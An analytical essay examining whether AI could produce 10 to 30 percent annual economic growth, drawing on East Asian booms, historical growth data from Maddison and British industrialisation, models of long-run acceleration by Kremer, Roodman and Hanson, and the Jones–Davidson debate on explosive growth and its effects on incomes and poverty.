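Inoue was not convinced that Japan had run out of technology to copy. Total factor productivity grew as fast in the late 1970s as in the early 1960s, and the big change was that the capital stock grew much more slowly. But the return on capital fell from 40 percent in the late 1960s to about 19 percent in the late 1980s. Returns would be expected to fall if firms had already made the most profitable investments, so the figures fit the catch-up explanation too.

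China may be slowing while it is much further behind the United States than its neighbours were when they slowed. Its output per person rose from 2.6 percent of the American level in 1978 to 30 percent in 2023. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues project that if China's technology follows its neighbours' recent path, output per person will reach only 38 percent of the American level by 2100, and total American output will be growing faster than China's by 2034. If China's technology eventually reaches 70 percent of the American level instead, the 2100 projection rises to 72 percent.

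### Fast growth rarely lasts

Other countries' experience gives a way to judge these booms without knowing their causes. A country that grew quickly in one decade usually grew much closer to the world average in the next, a pattern statisticians call regression to the mean. Pritchett and Summers found that differences in countries' growth in one decade explained only 6 to 13 percent of the differences in the next. If a country grows 5 percentage points faster than average for a decade, the best guess is that it will grow only 1 to 2 points faster in the following one.

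They also list 28 periods since 1950 in which a country grew more than 6 percent a year per person. The median length was nine years, though their method cannot detect periods shorter than eight years. Of the 21 that had ended, 19 ended in a slowdown, and the other two, South Korea's in 1982 and China's in 1991, ended in faster growth. Median growth in the period after a boom was 2.1 percent a year, close to the world average.

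Growth per person did not reach 10 percent a year in any period on the list. The fastest was 9.8 percent a year, in Trinidad and Tobago. Equatorial Guinea, a small oil producer with very uneven growth, is not on the list.

Growth also slows in countries that still have plenty to copy. Brazil's output per person grew 5.2 percent a year from 1967 to 1980 and then barely grew for 22 years. Pritchett and Summers found that a country's growth rate predicted a slowdown much better than its income level did. They were more confident that China's growth would slow than they were about the cause.

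Their forecast for China was fairly accurate. They predicted growth per person of 5.0 percent a year from 2013 to 2023, allowing for regression to the mean and for China's lower income. Continuing the previous decade's trend would have meant 9.7 percent. Actual growth was a little under 6 percent, according to official figures.

This pattern is a reason not to project any boom far into the future, including one that AI might start. It is weaker evidence that AI could never start one, because growth in these countries fell back towards a world average of about 2 percent a year per person, and a technology that raised growth everywhere would raise that average.

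### Fast growth without catching up

The three fastest periods of growth on Pritchett and Summers' list were all in oil and gas producers: Trinidad and Tobago, Gabon and Angola. Gabon's output per person grew 9.3 percent a year from 1968 to 1976, then shrank 2.7 percent a year. Guyana's boom also comes from oil. Foreign companies brought the technology, and pumping the oil takes few local workers. The rest of Guyana's economy grew about 12 percent a year from 2022 to 2024, by the government's figures, mostly because oil money paid for construction. No other country can copy this without finding a similar amount of oil per person.

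Ireland's statistics office first estimated the country's growth in 2015 at 7.8 percent, then revised it to 26.3 percent in July 2016, though employment had risen only a few percent. Multinational companies had moved patents and other intellectual property onto the books of their Irish subsidiaries, so profits from goods made elsewhere began to count as Irish output. Irish statisticians later introduced modified gross national income to remove most of this distortion. Ireland had a real boom earlier, from 1987 to 2002, when growth per person was 6.4 percent a year. That boom was largely catch-up, and growth then fell to 0.4 percent.

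The United States in the Second World War is the best example of double-digit growth in an economy that was already the world's leader. Real GDP grew 17.7 percent in 1941, 18.9 percent in 1942 and 17.0 percent in 1943, and by 1944 it was nearly twice its 1939 level. Counting the recovery from the Depression, the economy grew about 10 percent a year for the ten years from 1934 to 1944.

It did so largely by putting idle people and factories to work. Unemployment fell from about one worker in six in 1939 to about one in a hundred in 1944, and millions of women took paid jobs. Output fell 11.6 percent in 1946 as war production ended. Wartime GDP is also hard to interpret because the government bought tanks and bombers at prices not set by a market. Robert Higgs argues in *Wartime Prosperity?* (1992) that consumers were much worse off than the figures suggest. Alexander Field finds in *The Economic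 Consequences of U.S. Mobilization for the Second World War* (2022) that manufacturing productivity fell during the war.

### Could AI replace borrowed technology and spare labour?

East Asia's booms show that a country can build factories, ports and whole cities, train workers in new trades, and expand its banks and schools at the same time, all quickly enough for double-digit growth. But Japan, South Korea and China were copying technology from countries that were growing much more slowly. They were also fairly small parts of the world economy when they started. Japan produced 3 percent of world output in 1950 and China less than 5 percent in 1973, so each could sell its exports to much larger markets and import the oil and ore it needed. If the whole world grew 10 percent a year, it would have no outside customers or suppliers, and it would have to invent new technology instead of copying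 it.

High investment would also be harder at the frontier. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues put the American capital stock at about 3.3 times annual output and assume that 3.9 percent of it wears out each year. At those values, the United States would have to invest about 46 percent of its output to grow 10 percent a year, compared with roughly 21 percent today. AI could lower that figure by getting more output from the same capital.

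People who expect fast growth reply that AI could drive it as foreign technology and farm workers did in East Asia. On technology, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that once AI matches human researchers, it could produce a century of progress in less than ten years. Human research effort grows less than 5 percent a year, while the total amount of thinking that AI systems can do is growing far faster. Firms in the richest countries would then have a large stock of new technology to adopt, as Japanese firms did in 1950.

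Unlike the technology Japan copied, AI-designed technology would still need testing, and some of it would fail. A Japanese firm could visit an American factory and see that the machines worked and that people bought the products. Copying also gave Japan the results of decades of experiments that other countries had already paid for, whereas AI would have to run many of its own. The comparison with Japan holds best in fields where computers can do the testing, such as software.

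*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) argues that if an AI system can do a person's job, investors can add workers by buying more computers, so the workforce can grow as fast as they are willing to spend. Whether this produces explosive growth depends largely on how much it costs to build a system that can replace one worker. Japan and South Korea eventually ran short of farmers to move into factories, but the supply of AI workers could keep growing as long as the supply of chips and electricity did.

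## How fast the industrial revolutions were

World economic growth has sped up before. Between 1500 and 1820, world output took more than 200 years to double, but by the late nineteenth century it was doubling about every 33 years. People who expect AI to bring 10 percent growth often cite this acceleration as a precedent.

The growth rates below, in percent a year, come from Maddison's *The World Economy, 1–2001 AD*. The last column shows how much output the world added in an average year, worked out from Maddison's totals in billions of 1990 dollars.

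| | World GDP | Population | GDP per person | Average yearly gain in GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1000–1500 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.3 |
| 1500–1820 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 1.4 |
| 1820–70 | 0.93 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 8.3 |
| 1870–1913 | 2.11 | 0.80 | 1.30 | 38 |
| 1913–50 | 1.82 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 70 |

Before 1820, most economic growth came from population growth. Output per person then began to rise steadily too, though two world wars and the Depression slowed the rise after 1913.

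### How a jump from 3 to 10 percent compares

A rise in world GDP growth from 3 percent a year to 7 or 10 percent would not be unusual as a ratio. Growth would rise by a factor of 2.3 or 3.3, compared with 2.9 after 1820 and another 2.3 after 1870. Growth in output per person rose about tenfold after 1820. For GDP to grow 10 percent a year today, growth per person would have to rise from about 2 percent a year to about 9, which is a larger proportional increase than the one after 1870 but much smaller than the one after 1820.

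An AI-driven acceleration in growth would be faster than any before it. According to Tom Davidson's 2021 report for the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, world growth first passed 0.3 percent a year around 1400 and 3 percent shortly after 1900, so a tenfold rise took about five centuries. In Maddison's figures, growth did not reach 3.3 times its 1820–70 rate until after 1950.

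The post-war boom is the closest precedent for a fast jump in growth. World growth averaged 1.82 percent a year from 1913 to 1950 and 4.90 percent from 1950 to 1973, about 2.7 times the earlier rate, with no long transition. But the wars and the Depression had held down the earlier rate, and much of the boom came from rebuilding and from poorer countries catching up with richer ones. Forecasts of 10 percent growth within a decade or two imply a larger jump, from a normal starting rate and without richer countries to copy.

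The yearly increase in output would also be unprecedented. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) puts world output in 2019 at $73.6 trillion in 1990 prices. Growth of 10 percent would add $7.4 trillion in the first year, which is more than the world's entire output in 1950 ($5.3 trillion). Growth of 3 percent would add $2.2 trillion. At 10 percent, the gain per person would be roughly $860 a year, compared with $4 in 1820–70 and $86 during the post-war boom.

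This last comparison may overstate how hard the jump is, because a larger economy also has more workers and machines to expand with. The comparison matters most for things that do not grow with the economy, such as land and easily mined ore.

### Figures before 1820 are partly guesswork

Maddison warned that his estimates for years before 1820 involve more conjecture than the later ones. Some are plainly assumptions. He puts Chinese output per person at 600 dollars in 1500, 1600, 1700 and 1820, and assumes that Eastern Europe's grew 0.1 percent a year over the whole period.

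*GDP per capita since 1820* (Bolt, Timmer and van Zanden, 2014) grades the evidence by region. It rates every region's data for 1820 as low quality or as estimates, and only Western Europe's data are rated higher for 1870. It also gives two reasons historical figures can overstate growth. Surviving records cover fast-growing activities such as foreign trade and railways better than farming or domestic work. And when families start buying bread or clothes they used to make at home, GDP rises even if they have no more of either.

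Small errors in the early figures greatly change the ratios. If world output per person in 1500 was 15 percent lower than Maddison estimated, it grew 0.10 percent a year from then until 1820, instead of 0.05. Growth would then have sped up about fivefold after 1820, rather than tenfold.

The acceleration itself is much more certain. If output per person had already been growing 0.54 percent a year since 1500, reaching 667 dollars in 1820, it would have started at about 120 dollars, well below the 400 dollars that Maddison considered bare subsistence. Using the newest data, the Groningen Growth and Development Centre also reports that some places grew before 1820, but that the world economy as a whole accelerated only afterwards.

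### Britain's slow Industrial Revolution

Britain industrialised first, but its growth during the Industrial Revolution was slow by modern standards. Its early records are unusually good. The table compares estimates that Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley published in 1992 with those in Broadberry and van Leeuwen's *British Economic Growth and the Business Cycle, 1700-1870* (2010). All figures are in percent a year, and the last two columns are from Broadberry and van Leeuwen.

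| | GDP, Crafts and Harley | GDP, Broadberry and van Leeuwen | Population | GDP per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1700–60 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| 1760–80 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.19 |
| 1780–1801 | 1.38 | 1.54 | 0.97 | 0.56 |
| 1801–30 | 1.90 | 1.69 | 1.43 | 0.25 |
| 1830–70 | | 2.40 | 1.18 | 1.22 |

British GDP growth rose nearly fourfold, to 2.4 percent a year, but this took more than a century. The growth rate of output per person in 1801–30 is sensitive to the choice of years. Broadberry and van Leeuwen get 0.42 percent a year instead of 0.25 when they use ten-year averages.

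Economists used to think that growth had been faster, partly because of a mistake in an index of industrial output that Walther Hoffmann published in 1955. Hoffmann had data for industries that made up only 56 percent of industrial output, and he scaled them all up in proportion to represent the whole. This nearly doubled the weight of cotton and iron, which grew much faster than the rest, so the index overstated growth. Crafts and Harley each noticed the problem in the 1980s and corrected it by scaling up only the industries other than cotton and iron.

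Suppose, using made-up numbers, that cotton and iron are 15 percent of industry and grow 5 percent a year, while everything else grows 1 percent. Industry as a whole then grows 1.6 percent a year. But if only 56 percent of industry has data, Hoffmann's method gives cotton and iron a weight of 27 percent, which raises the growth estimate to 2.1 percent.

Crafts also found that the standard estimates of the 1960s, by Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole, showed commerce growing implausibly fast in the early nineteenth century.

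Growth was slow mainly because the famous inventions changed only part of the economy. From 1801 to 1830 industry grew 2.59 percent a year, services 1.79 percent and agriculture 0.45 percent. Weighting each by its share of the economy in 1801 gives

$$0.32 \times 2.59 + 0.37 \times 1.79 + 0.31 \times 0.45 \approx 1.6 \text{ percent.}$$

Industry contributed only about half of the total. *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth* (Crafts and Mills, 2016) estimates that trend growth in British industrial output peaked at 2.99 percent a year in 1842. British industry at the height of the Industrial Revolution was therefore growing about as fast as the world economy does now.

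Population growth absorbed much of the extra output, and real wages rose slowly. Crafts (2021) argues in *Understanding productivity growth in the industrial revolution* that this slow rise may count as a good outcome, because such a large population surge might have made people poorer in an earlier century. Crafts concludes that growth accelerated gradually, without a sudden "take-off".

Antràs and Voth (2000) tested the low estimates with separate evidence. A more productive economy can pay higher wages, rents and profits relative to prices, so economists can estimate productivity growth from these payments and prices without measuring output. They estimated that total factor productivity (TFP) hardly grew from 1770 to 1800 and then grew faster.

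Estimates of British growth still differ somewhat. Crafts, in *Productivity Growth during the British Industrial Revolution*, uses new evidence that Britain already had many industrial workers in the mid-eighteenth century. If the industrial workforce grew less than economists had assumed, output per industrial worker must have grown more. Crafts's revised estimate of productivity growth in industry is higher than those of the 1980s but still lower than the older ones. Gregory Clark, by contrast, argues for slower growth before the Industrial Revolution, finding that English incomes around the time it began were no higher than they had been 400 years earlier.

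### Steam, electricity and computers

*Factor Prices*, the published version of Antràs and Voth's study, raises the possibility that productivity regularly grows slowly after major inventions, a pattern that steam, electricity and computers all fit.

James Watt patented an improved steam engine in 1769. Crafts (2004), in *Productivity Growth in the Industrial Revolution*, finds that steam's effect on productivity was fairly small and came very late. Elsewhere, Crafts estimates the effect at about 0.02 percentage points a year in 1800–30 and 0.4 points in 1850–70, some 80 years after the patent. Early engines burned so much coal that many mills kept using water power, and railways and cheaper high-pressure engines came later.

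Electricity took about 40 years to become the main source of power for machinery in American factories, as *The Dynamo and the Computer* (Paul David, 1990) describes. Thomas Edison opened power stations in London and New York in 1882, but electric motors still provided less than 5 percent of the power that drove factory machinery in 1899, and they didn't pass half until around 1920.

Much of the delay came from the way factories were laid out for steam power. A single engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts carried power from the shaft to each machine. At first, many owners replaced the engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts, which saved some fuel but changed little else. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Firms could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put them in cheaper single-storey buildings and stop one without stopping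 the rest. Few owners would tear down a working factory to do this, so much of the change came only when firms built new factories.

American manufacturing productivity barely grew in the 1910s and then grew about 5 percent a year in the 1920s. David attributes roughly half of that acceleration to electric motors. Manufacturing was about a quarter of the economy, so motors added about 0.6 percentage points a year to national productivity growth.

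David wrote about electricity to explain why productivity growth had slowed even though firms had been buying computers since the 1950s and the microprocessor had arrived in 1971. Robert Solow joked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. David thought the gains from computers might be late, as they had been with electricity.

The revival began about five years later. American output per hour grew about 1.5 percent a year from 1973 to 1995 and almost 3 percent a year from 1995 to 2004. Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, in *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s* (2000), attribute about two thirds of the initial speed-up of around 1 percentage point to computers and related equipment. After 2004, growth fell back to roughly its old rate.

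The lag seems to have shortened from 80 years to 40 and then to 25, but this depends on the starting date chosen. If the computer era is dated from the first commercial computers in 1951 instead of the microprocessor, its lag was about 45 years, slightly longer than for electricity. AI could spread faster than any of these earlier technologies because it runs on computers and networks that firms already have, but reorganising work around it could still take years.

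The small size of these gains is a bigger problem for the comparison with 10 percent growth. None of the three technologies added as much as 1 percentage point a year to national productivity growth for a whole decade. American output per person has grown 1.8 percent a year since 1870, and that rate already includes the effects of electricity and computers. If AI has a similar effect, it might keep growth near 2 percent or raise it to 3. To bring 10 percent growth, it would have to do something those technologies did not, such as take over most research or most work.

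### The case for one long acceleration

Some researchers think the last 150 years are too short a period to judge by. Over thousands of years, growth has tended to be faster when the world economy was larger. Michael Kremer offered an explanation in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993): more people come up with more ideas, those ideas help produce more food, and in a world near subsistence more food supports more people. Kremer found that since one million BCE the population's growth rate had been roughly proportional to its size.

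Roodman writes the general relationship as

$$g = s\,Y^{B},$$

where $g$ is the growth rate, $Y$ is population or output, and $s$ and $B$ are constants. If $B$ is zero, growth is constant. Kremer's result corresponds to $B = 1$. With any $B$ above zero, growth keeps speeding up, and solving the equation gives

$$Y_t = \left[B\,s\,(T-t)\right]^{-1/B}, \qquad g_t = \frac{1}{B\,(T-t)}.$$

Output goes to infinity as the date approaches $T$. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues calculated such a date for world population and got Friday 13 November 2026, apparently as a joke. Population growth instead peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and has since fallen by more than half.

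Economic output followed the pattern somewhat longer. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) finds that world GDP rose roughly with the square of population until 1973. It explains that output per person above subsistence rose in proportion to population, so the total above subsistence rose with population squared.

Roodman fitted the equation to world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019, adding random shocks for events such as plagues and wars. In most periods, actual output was close to the middle of the model's predicted range. The model's median date for infinite output is 2047, give or take 16 years. Roodman takes this as a sign that the world economy is unstable and could grow or shrink dramatically, and does not expect output to become infinite. In a version that included natural resources that growth uses up, the simulated economy took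 off and then collapsed.

In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, Roodman (2026) still estimates a median year of 2047, and contrasts this with the more conventional expectation that world growth will settle at 2.5 percent a year or less.

In a reply published with *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman gives $B$ as about 0.55. With that value and no random shocks, the formula implies growth of 3 percent a year in 1986, about 9 percent in 2026 and 30 percent by about 2041. Davidson's *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* reports a similar result for the full model, which gives a 50 percent chance of 30 percent growth by 2043. Actual world growth in 2026 is about 3 percent, about a third of what the formula implies.

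Roodman tested the model by fitting it only to data from before each date and simulating what might come next. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least 90 percent of the simulations, while all four results since 1990 were low. If the model were right, highs and lows would be scattered at random. Instead, the nineteenth century looks like a break with the past and recent decades look like a slowdown.

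According to Davidson, growth levelled off because families in richer countries began to have fewer children as their incomes rose, starting around 1880. More output then no longer led to more people, and so to more inventors. If AI systems could replace human researchers and workers, more output would fund more AI systems, which would produce more ideas and more output, and growth might start accelerating again. Davidson's explanation fits both the long acceleration and the steady growth since 1900, but it depends on Kremer's mechanism being right.

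### The case for separate jumps

The economist Robin Hanson describes the same history as a few long periods of steady growth, separated by jumps. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, calls these periods growth modes. In Hanson's preferred version, a 2000 revision, there are three:

| Growth mode | Doubling time of world output | When it became the largest part of the economy |
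|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BCE |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

Output doubled about 250 times faster under farming than under hunting, and about 140 times faster under industry than under farming. If a future fourth mode of growth sped up by a similar factor, the doubling time would fall from industry's 6.3 years to between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. A simpler version of the model, in which output has doubled every 15 years since 1903, gives a future doubling time of between a few weeks and four years.

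Extrapolating from two jumps is very risky, and the model has predicted growth poorly since. A doubling time of 6.3 years means growth of more than 11 percent a year. Hanson expected the change from farming to industry to be very gradual, with the world only halfway through it in 2020. Even with that gradual change, the formula implies growth of about 5.7 percent a year by 2020, nearly twice the actual rate.

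In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel doubts that the early data can support either account. Kremer's population figures from 10,000 to 400 BCE seem to come from a single speculative paragraph in an older book. Archaeological data are somewhat better, but do not clearly show growth speeding up with the size of the economy. Garfinkel thinks a one-time change around the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well as a long acceleration. After some reading on the history of agriculture, Garfinkel also suspects that Kremer's theory overstates innovation's role in premodern growth.

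Whether population growth sped up between 10,000 BCE and 1500 depends on the population in year 1, which nobody knows to within a third. Roodman starts with 4 million people in 10,000 BCE, and Maddison estimates 231 million in year 1 and 438 million in 1500. On these figures, population grew 0.041 percent a year before year 1 and 0.043 percent afterwards, which is almost no acceleration. With the 170 million that Kremer used for year 1, growth rises from 0.037 to 0.063 percent a year.

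The AI researcher Paul Christiano accepted much of this criticism in a comment on Garfinkel's essay, but still preferred continuous acceleration. Christiano argued that a model with three separate growth rates and two dates for the jumps has more freedom to fit any data, so a good fit is less impressive. The reliable data begin around 1500, and since then growth has risen in several stages instead of jumping once. Garfinkel thinks the earlier period was probably too messy for any neat curve.

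Roodman also replied that a long acceleration only requires $B$ to be above zero, not equal to 1 as in Kremer's result, but agreed that growth may well have sped up in separate episodes, and that these may all be over. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, takes a similar middle position in *A note on historical economic growth*, calling the data a reasonable but ambiguous fit with continuous acceleration.

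### What each view implies about another jump

If growth has been accelerating continuously, the steady rates since 1900 are the exception, and 10 percent growth would be a return to the old pattern. Under Davidson's explanation, that return would require something that can do people's work, rather than only help them with it, and that grows with output, as population once did.

If growth has come in separate modes, another jump is possible, but its timing is very hard to predict. It might also give little warning, because a new mode starts as a small part of the economy. Christiano gives an example in which the automated part of the economy doubles every year or two. Once it makes up 10 percent of output, it adds at least 5 percentage points to total growth, and a year or two later at least 10. Christiano finds this reasonably plausible but doubts it would be abrupt enough to meet his definition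 of a "fast takeoff", partly because automated and ordinary production would depend on each other. The idea of modes gives no reason to expect 10 percent growth in particular, since the jumps in Hanson's model would take growth far past that rate.

If the Industrial Revolution was a one-time change, history gives no particular reason to expect another. It does not rule one out either, since an observer in 1700 could not have predicted the Industrial Revolution from the growth rates of the time. The case for 10 percent growth would then depend entirely on what AI can do and how quickly the rest of the economy can respond.

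## What 5, 7, 10, 15 or 30 percent a year would do to incomes

The difference between 3 and 7 percent annual growth is easy to miss in a single year but becomes large over a few decades. The table shows how long an economy takes to double at each rate, and how many times its starting size it reaches if the rate holds.

| Growth (% a year) | Doubling time (years) | After 10 years | After 15 years | After 30 years |
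|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 35 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 23 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 14 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 4.3 |
| 7 | 10 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 7.6 |
| 10 | 7.3 | 2.6 | 4.2 | 17 |
| 15 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 8.1 | 66 |
| 30 | 2.6 | 14 | 51 | 2,600 |

Moll and Imas advise thinking in levels, and the multiples are easier to judge as actual incomes. GDP per person in the United States was about 89,600 dollars in 2025, according to Statistics Times' *GDP per capita of United States*. At 2025 prices, growth of 2 percent a year would raise it to about 162,000 dollars by 2055, 7 percent to about 680,000, 10 percent to about 1.6 million, and 30 percent to more than 230 million.

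These figures assume that the growth rate is per person. If it refers to total output, population growth has to be subtracted first. Total growth of 10 percent a year for 30 years makes an economy 17 times as large. With population growing 0.3 percent a year, as in the advanced economies, income per person rises 16-fold. In countries where more than a tenth of people are extremely poor, population is growing nearly 2.5 percent a year (Mahler 2026, *Extreme Poverty*), so the same 10 percent growth would raise income per person only about 8-fold.

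### A century of growth in 26 years

Maddison estimates in *The World Economy, 1–2001 AD* that American output per person rose from 2,445 dollars in 1870 to 27,948 in 2001, at 1990 prices. World output per person rose from 667 dollars in 1820 to 6,049 in 2001. The table shows how many years the same gains would take at faster rates of growth per person.

| Gain in output per person | Actual years | At 5% | At 7% | At 10% | At 15% | At 30% |
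|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1870–2001 (11.4-fold) | 131 | 50 | 36 | 26 | 17 | 9 |
| World, 1820–2001 (9.1-fold) | 181 | 45 | 33 | 23 | 16 | 8 |
| United States, 1950–2001 (2.9-fold) | 51 | 22 | 16 | 11 | 8 | 4 |

Total American output rose 81-fold between 1870 and 2001, partly because the population grew sevenfold. At 10 percent a year, output would rise that much in 46 years.

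An equal gain in income would not require the same number of inventions, because an economy can also grow by making far more of what it already makes. GDP also measures the value of new goods imperfectly.

About half of American workers were in farming in 1870, and only a few percent were by 2001. Much of that change happened as children took different jobs from their parents. If a change of that size took 26 years, many people would have to change occupation mid-career, perhaps more than once.

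### From the world average to the American level

At purchasing power parity (PPP), world GDP per person was about 25,955 dollars in 2025, according to Statistics Times' *Gross World Product per capita* (2025). The American figure was about 3.5 times the world average. At a growth rate $g$ per person, the world average would reach the 2025 American level in

$$t = \frac{\ln(89{,}599 / 25{,}955)}{\ln(1+g)}$$

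years. That is 63 years at 2 percent, 18 years at 7 percent and 13 years at 10 percent. The 2 percent case is close to recent experience, since world output per person grew 1.9 percent a year from 1990 to 2024.

Using 2024 figures at 2021 prices adds about a year to the time needed at 2 percent growth, and less at the faster rates. The world average in 2024 was 21,405 dollars and the American average 75,492, according to Trading Economics' *United States GDP per capita PPP*.

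If every country grew 7 percent a year for 18 years, the average world income would rise to about the present American level. The average American income would by then be about 303,000 dollars, still 3.5 times the world average.

GDP per person is also much higher than what a typical person spends. At 2021 prices, world GDP per person is about 59 dollars a day, but average consumption is only about 22 dollars a day, according to the World Bank's *The extreme poor are being left behind in a growing world* (2026). Much of the difference is investment and government spending, and household surveys miss some consumption. How much a typical person gained would also depend on how evenly the gains were divided.

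### What an American income buys

American homes have more than two rooms per person on average, and nearly all have running water and electricity. Life expectancy is about 79 years, compared with about 73 worldwide. Adults have had about 14 years of schooling, compared with about 9 worldwide. American workers work about 1,800 hours a year, down from roughly 3,000 in 1870.

Health and education do not rise in fixed proportion to income. In 2023, Norway's income per person was nearly twice Australia's, according to the United Nations Development Programme's *Human Development Index and its components* (2025). But life expectancy was 83.9 years in Australia and 83.3 in Norway, and Australian children could expect about two more years of education. Both countries rank near the top of the index, so the comparison leaves out rich countries with worse health, such as the United States. It still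 suggests that, with today's medicine, doubling a rich country's income need not lengthen lives. If AI brought better medicine along with faster growth, life expectancy could rise much more.

People can also take some of the gain as free time. German workers average around 1,340 hours a year, about a quarter fewer than Americans. If output per hour grew 7 percent a year for 15 years, a country could halve its working hours and still have 38 percent more income.

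Health and schooling can stall even while the world economy grows. World output grew 3.5 percent in 2025. That year the Human Development Index, which combines income with life expectancy and education, rose by only 0.001, compared with about 0.005 a year before 2020, according to UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026* (2026).

### If fast growth reached the poorest countries

The World Bank counts people as extremely poor if they live on less than 3 dollars a day at 2021 prices, adjusted for local living costs. The World Bank (2026) estimates that 824 million people, or 10.1 percent of the world's population, were below that line in 2024, and projects 9.8 percent for 2026.

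People in extreme poverty consume about 1.95 dollars a day on average. Someone at that average whose consumption grew 2 percent a year would take 22 years to reach 3 dollars a day. At 7 percent it would take just over 6 years, and at 10 percent between 4 and 5. Someone living on 1 dollar a day would need 55 years at 2 percent and about 12 at 10 percent.

Judging by recent history, world growth might not automatically reach the extremely poor. The World Bank found that from 1990 to 2026, average consumption rose about 70 percent worldwide but only 10 percent among the extremely poor. Part of the difference arises because people leave the group once their consumption rises above 3 dollars a day, which limits how far the group's average can rise. But that average has actually fallen over the past decade, as extreme poverty has become more concentrated in sub-Saharan Africa.

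Growth has reduced extreme poverty much more where it was fast and widely shared. The number of extremely poor people fell from about 2.3 billion in 1990 to 811 million in 2026, which the World Bank attributes largely to growth in East and South Asia. If every country reduced poverty as fast as South Korea once did, 1.2 percent of the world's population would be extremely poor by 2050, according to the World Bank's *Five facts about extreme poverty in the world in long time horizon* (2026). On current paths, Mahler expects the share to rise to about 15 percent, adding more than 600 million people, partly because population is growing fastest in the poorest countries.

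Many of the obstacles are political. Mahler counts 43 countries that are not on course to reduce extreme poverty to 10 percent by 2050. All but ten suffer from conflict, poor economic management or high corruption. AI could give people there cheap medical advice and teaching, but it would not by itself end a civil war or make property secure.

The 3-dollar line is also very low. About 85 percent of people live on less than 30 dollars a day, according to Our World in Data's *How much economic growth is necessary to reduce global poverty substantially?* (2021). Max Roser, the site's founder, calculated that the world economy would have to grow at least fivefold for poverty measured by that line to fall substantially, even with a massive reduction in inequality. A fivefold increase takes 54 years at 3 percent, 24 years at 7 percent and 17 years at 10 percent.

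### Is 30 percent growth too large to imagine?

In *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*, a review of Tom Davidson's report, the economist Benjamin Jones found 30 percent growth very unlikely. He points out that at this rate people would be about 1,000 times richer after 25 years, while American income per person today is only about 100 times the minimum needed to survive. The world would have to repeat all the gains of human history "not just once but ten times over", he writes.

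At 30 percent a year, incomes would be about 700 times as high after 25 years. Whether that amounts to ten times the progress of all history so far depends on how gains are counted. A rise to 100 times the survival minimum is between six and seven doublings, and a further 700-fold rise is between nine and ten. The 25 years would therefore hold about one and a half times the progress of all history so far if progress is measured in doublings, and about 700 times if it is measured in dollars. Davidson adds that much early progress went into supporting more people, which income per person leaves out, and Jones accepted that the comparison may have been overstated.

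Davidson's main reply is that the difficulty of imagining something is weak evidence against it. If economists in 1600 had discussed growth of 3 percent a year, a sceptic could have said that the economy would have to double about every 25 years, packing centuries of progress into a decade. That would have sounded absurd, but growth did later reach that rate.

This is a good reason not to dismiss 30 percent growth out of hand, but it does little to show that such growth is likely. Davidson chose an acceleration that we know happened, and there is no list of the accelerations that people imagined but that never came. The sceptic of 1600 would also have been right for about 350 years, since Maddison's figures show that world growth averaged less than 3 percent a year in every period before 1950.

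Jones also doubts that productivity could double every two and a half years, because equipment would have to be replaced almost as soon as it was installed. Air travel needed airports, supply chains and trained pilots, and whatever replaced it would need its own equivalents. Airlines and pilots would lose money and might persuade governments to slow the change. These obstacles would also exist at 10 percent growth, but firms would have about seven years between doublings to adjust.

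Davidson suggests a path that needs less new infrastructure. Some people already consume more than 1 million dollars' worth of goods and services a year. If AI let everyone consume that much, world output per person would rise about 100-fold from Davidson's starting figure of 10,000 dollars, which would take 18 years at 30 percent growth. From today's 25,955 dollars at PPP, the rise would be 39-fold and take 14 years at 30 percent or 38 years at 10 percent.

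The example shows that incomes could rise a long way without any new kinds of goods. It is less convincing on infrastructure, because very rich people live in large houses and travel a lot. They also buy things that not everyone can have, such as homes in the best locations.

Jones replied that raising everyone to existing high incomes is mostly a matter of poor countries catching up, and that corruption, conflict and weak property rights hold them back. Davidson thought AI could still help by supplying skills. Skilled people who move to poor countries often earn nearly as much as they would in rich ones, which suggests that a shortage of skills is part of the problem.

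They also disagreed about how much AI could raise output if it made half of all tasks infinitely productive and left the rest unchanged. Jones calculated that income would rise by only 50 percent, because the remaining tasks would limit total output. Davidson assumed that tasks can substitute for one another somewhat more easily and calculated a fourfold increase. Spread over ten years, Jones's figure would add about 4 percent a year to output and Davidson's about 15 percent. In both cases the extra growth would then stop unless AI also improved the other tasks.

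### How long fast growth lasts

Jones found 30 percent growth more plausible if it lasted only about a decade. After a century at that rate, people would be about 250 billion times richer. Davidson agreed that such growth is less likely the longer it is assumed to last.

The length of a boom usually matters more than its peak growth rate. The table gives the size of the economy on several growth paths, as a multiple of its starting size. In the two gradual cases, growth rises from 3 to 10 percent in equal yearly steps and then stays at 10.

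| Growth path | After 10 years | After 15 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% throughout | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| 30% for one year, then 3% | 1.7 | 2.0 | 3.1 |
| 5% throughout | 1.6 | 2.1 | 4.3 |
| 10% for ten years, then 3% | 2.6 | 3.0 | 4.7 |
| Gradual rise to 10% over 20 years | 1.6 | 2.3 | 9.4 |
| Gradual rise to 10% over 10 years | 1.9 | 3.1 | 13 |
| 10% throughout | 2.6 | 4.2 | 17 |
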